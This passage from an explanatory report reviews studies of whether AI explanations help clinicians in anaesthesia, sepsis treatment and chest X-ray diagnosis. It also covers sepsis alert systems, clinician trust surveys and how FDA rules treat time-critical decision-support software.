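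Five minutes is plenty of time for an explanation. The most useful reasons are those the anaesthetist can act on. For example, the anaesthetist can respond to a low breathing volume by adjusting the ventilator, but can't change the patient's weight during the operation, even though weight may raise the risk just as much.

In a test on recorded operations, anaesthetists predicted episodes of low oxygen better with Prescience's predictions and reasons than without them. The developers estimated that if anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of these episodes, they could anticipate 30% with Prescience's help. Because the anaesthetists saw the predictions and reasons together, the test doesn't show how much the reasons contributed. They also weren't looking after a patient while making their predictions, as they would be during a real operation.

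A randomised trial during real operations tested a different warning system, which analyses the blood pressure waveform and warns when the pressure is likely to drop. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* reports that patients spent a median of 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure when the team had the warnings, compared with 32.7 minutes under standard care. The trial compared the warnings with standard care, so it can't show whether an explanation would have helped further.

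Few such systems have reached everyday practice. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) finds that machine-learning models consistently predict complications better than conventional scores, but that hospitals have largely not adopted them. Developers already use Shapley values widely to explain these models, so a lack of explanations is unlikely to be the only obstacle to adoption.

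### Prescribing for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously. Doctors treat the low pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can kill, and experts often disagree about the right dose.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed both treatments for 16 patients described on a screen. Each doctor used four kinds of display. The explanation listed the inputs that most influenced the AI's recommendation. The table shows how much the average fluid dose differed from what doctors prescribed without help.

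| Display | Change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data only | – | 83 |
| With other doctors' doses | 70 | 83 |
| With the AI's dose | 90 | 79 |
| With the AI's dose and an explanation | 85 | 83 |

The AI's dose clearly influenced the doctors, but adding an explanation didn't make them follow it more closely. The explanation also didn't significantly change the time they took, so they probably read it very quickly or skipped it. Some doctors said the listed inputs made no physiological sense. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the explained advice. Because nobody knows the correct doses for these patients, the experiment can't show whether the AI improved the prescriptions.

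Clinicians can also react very differently to AI advice, which an average can hide. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients with sepsis, three of them with AI advice. The researchers picked moments when the AI disagreed with common practice. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Twelve negotiated with it, for example by accepting the fluids but refusing the vasopressor, or postponing part of the treatment. Three followed it completely when they were unsure and otherwise decided alone, and two always accepted at least part of it.

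Clinicians chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time whether or not they saw an explanation, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen the advice. When they saw a chart of the most important inputs, they rated the AI as more useful and said it increased their confidence, but they agreed with it no more often. They always saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity may have raised those ratings too.

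The chart also gave some doctors extra work. One had assumed that a recommendation depended on the pressure in a central vein, but the chart showed that it depended on a change in blood urea, a measure of kidney function. The doctor then spent effort trying to guess where the advice came from. An unexpected reason can reveal an error or a real pattern that the doctor had missed, but a hurried operator doesn't have time to find out which.

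Eleven of the clinicians said they would next collect more information at the bedside. They might raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responds, or look at the heart with ultrasound. Unlike the Patriot crew's repeated query, these checks bring in new evidence. But they take minutes, so they are practical when choosing a fluid dose and much less so when a patient is bleeding to death.

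### Unsafe doses and where doctors looked

Explanations matter most when the AI's advice is dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care doctors treated six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing a nurse. They prescribed fluids and a vasopressor, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their doses. For two patients, the recommendation was deliberately unsafe, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for someone with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

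A large screen showed the recommendation with four explanations around it:

- how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives
- how the dose would change the predicted risk of death
- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had most influenced the advice.

The researchers asked doctors whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe doses, but this includes doctors who didn't stop the dose but asked for a senior or second opinion, which may come too late in an emergency. The nurse then tried to persuade each doctor to accept one of the unsafe doses, and two of the 38 agreed, both junior.

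Some of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed usable recordings from 19 of them and counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

| Average fixations per patient | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Each explanation | 75 | 94 |

Doctors looked at the screen significantly more when the advice was unsafe, but almost all of the extra looking was at the recommendation. They didn't look significantly more at the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. They didn't look back at the monitor or the chart any more than after safe advice. Many probably recognised an extreme dose from what they already knew about the patient.

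Nagendran and colleagues don't give the total time doctors spent on each explanation, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The average fixation lasted at least 0.135 seconds, so doctors spent at least 10 seconds on each explanation when the advice was safe and about 13 when it was unsafe. Looking at all four explanations would therefore take 40 to 50 seconds, about four times the 12 seconds available in the earlier example. As in the 2023 experiment, ratings were a poor guide to behaviour, since how useful doctors found an explanation was unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

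The simulation provided no evidence that explanations helped doctors reject unsafe doses, but it wasn't a fair test of whether they could. Every doctor saw explanations, so there was no comparison group. For each patient, the researchers also showed the same explanations whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so the explanations didn't describe the reasoning behind the unsafe dose and couldn't have revealed a flaw in it. In a better test, some doctors would see the unsafe dose with reasons that fit it, and others would see the dose alone.

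The doctors also had no time pressure and averaged 5.4 minutes per patient. With less time or subtler errors, they would probably have stopped fewer unsafe doses. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), a small online experiment, suggests that results can be worse. In it, 59 nurses and nine physicians judged AI advice on short descriptions of common illnesses. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones.

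Participants rated the wrong advice as less trustworthy and still accepted half of it, so a trust questionnaire would have missed much of the problem. Nurses don't usually diagnose such cases alone, which may explain part of the gap between them and the intensive care doctors. One of the two sets of cases had a 45-second limit, but the cases also differed between the sets, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the limit.

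### Hard cases and simple advice

AI advice may be weakest for complicated patients, the ones doctors most want help with. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) compared a model's advice with the treatment that 6,928 past patients received. Overall, the advice was associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for those whose treatment options differed widely.

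They then gave six such cases to 228 US critical care physicians, who took a median of 106 seconds per decision. Each physician decided one case alone and the others with one form of advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible plan beforehand. The last column shows how often a physician who always followed the advice would have chosen one of the best plans.

| Form of advice | Physicians chose a best plan | Always following the advice |
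|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56% | 32% |
| Two or three options to consider | 48% | 31% |
| One to three options to avoid | 43% | 43% |

Physicians did not do significantly better with any form of advice than with none. They did significantly better with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid, although the recommendation was often poor. When it was poor, they often chose a similar plan, such as one with the same fluids but a different level of vasopressor. These similar plans were much more likely to be among the best than plans that differed more from the recommendation. Adjusting the recommendation in this way resembles the negotiating in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*.

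Some physicians copied the advice. Overall, physicians chose exactly the recommended plan in 27% of decisions when they saw it, compared with 8% when they didn't, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good advice. A few wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient, while others found it frustrating to get several conflicting options with similar confidence. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that doctors can put more effort into the patient when they get a simple recommendation, because a list makes them spend that effort interpreting the AI.

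The experiment varied the form of the advice but didn't test explanations separately. Its result still supports showing one clear recommendation first and putting the alternatives behind a click, which Sivaraman and colleagues also suggest. Sorting through several options would be even harder with less than 106 seconds available.

### Explanations as a remedy for a biased model

The largest of these tests of explanations used a model that made systematic errors. In a randomised study published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were pictures that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that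 had influenced the model.

Each clinician saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased model, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how much their accuracy changed with AI.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
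| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that explanations didn't mitigate the harm done by the biased model. They recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians had lost, a difference that wasn't significant.

The highlights did show that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To use this information, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, know that bone density doesn't indicate pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. A written warning such as "Based partly on bone density" would have removed the first step. But someone would have to discover the problem before writing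 the warning, and by then it would be better to fix the model.

The study set no hard deadline, so lack of time can't explain why the highlights failed. Clinicians in a crowded emergency department would have even less chance to work through those three steps.

Highlighting the parts of a scan that influenced a model's prediction also adds little when the model isn't biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the highlights. The improvement from adding highlights wasn't statistically significant.

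### Sepsis alerts in everyday use

Hospitals have used sepsis alerts for years. A typical alert appears when a risk score passes a threshold, and the clinician can agree with, disagree with or dismiss it. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) reports interviews with six experienced clinicians whose hospital had recently adopted such a system. The researchers note that clinicians are held responsible for a wrong diagnosis and the AI isn't, which is one reason clinicians trust their own judgement more. A score alone gives them little reason to reconsider that judgement.

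Some later systems give short reasons with their alerts. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, links each alert to a page that shows the patient's relevant measurements and lets the clinician confirm or dismiss the alert. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

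That comparison wasn't randomised. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner when the diagnosis was clearer or the ward was quieter, and statistical adjustment can't remove every such difference. At two emergency departments in San Diego, nurses received alerts from the COMPOSER system with the main factors behind each one. Boussina and colleagues (2024) estimated that in-hospital deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after COMPOSER was introduced. Other changes in care over the same period could have contributed.

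Duke University's Sepsis Watch relies on trained nurses instead of on-screen explanations. The nurses monitor the risk scores and phone the emergency doctor about patients who need attention. The doctor can question the nurse, who knows the system and has looked at the patient's record. This takes staff time, but it doesn't require every doctor to learn how to interpret a model while treating someone.

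None of these evaluations compared the same alert with and without reasons. The lower death rates in the first two can't be credited to the explanations, because the alerts also led staff to review patients sooner. A hospital could test the effect of explanations fairly easily by showing the reasons for a random half of its alerts and measuring how quickly staff respond and how many false alarms they treat.

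### Trust falls as patients get sicker

Clinicians seem least willing to trust AI when time is shortest. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026), 57 clinicians at one US health system said whether they would trust AI recommendations for different patients.

| Patient | Clinicians who would trust the AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% |
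| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% |
| Emergency patient without a diagnosis | 44% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% |

The sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for critically ill patients runs from 32% to 57%, so the last three figures are indistinguishable, though the drop from stable patients is clear. The respondents were volunteers answering questions about imagined situations. They completed the survey in early 2025, so it doesn't reflect experience with newer systems.

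In the same survey, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding an AI's output increases their trust. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, Tun, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 studies and found the same theme, along with training, reliability and a good fit with clinical work. Most of those studies used interviews or other qualitative methods. In the prescribing experiments, though, explanations hardly changed what clinicians did.

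Lower trust for sicker patients may also be sensible, because a mistake does them more harm. Sivaraman and colleagues found that the AI's advice was worse for patients with many abnormal results, but not significantly worse for those with the highest severity-of-illness scores. To match trust to reliability, designers therefore need to know which patients get worse advice, and severity of illness may not identify them.

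### Urgent decisions under US device rules

In the United States, the time available can determine how the law treats decision-support software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises clinicians if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. An explanation can therefore help a product qualify for the exemption.

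In its September 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA interpreted the law's exemption as excluding software for time-critical decisions. The FDA reasoned that people over-rely on automated advice more when they must act urgently, because they lack time to consider other information. One of its examples of a device was software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a clinician. The 2022 guidance also excluded software that gives one specific treatment recommendation instead of a list of options.

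A revised version replaced it in January 2026 and relaxed the rule on single recommendations. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. This relief doesn't cover software for urgent decisions, which the agency still regards as a device because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice.

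The trauma display tested by Mastrianni and colleagues would probably count as a device under both versions, even if it listed its findings clearly. A tool that proposes a sepsis plan for the next four hours is harder to classify. Physicians spent less than two minutes on such plans in the experiment, but on a ward they could often take longer. The FDA does not specify a time limit that separates urgent decisions from ordinary ones.

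Like EASA, the FDA doubts that a hurried person can use an explanation. Manufacturers may still show one, but it doesn't exempt the software from device regulation, and they may have to provide evidence that the software is safe and effective before selling it.
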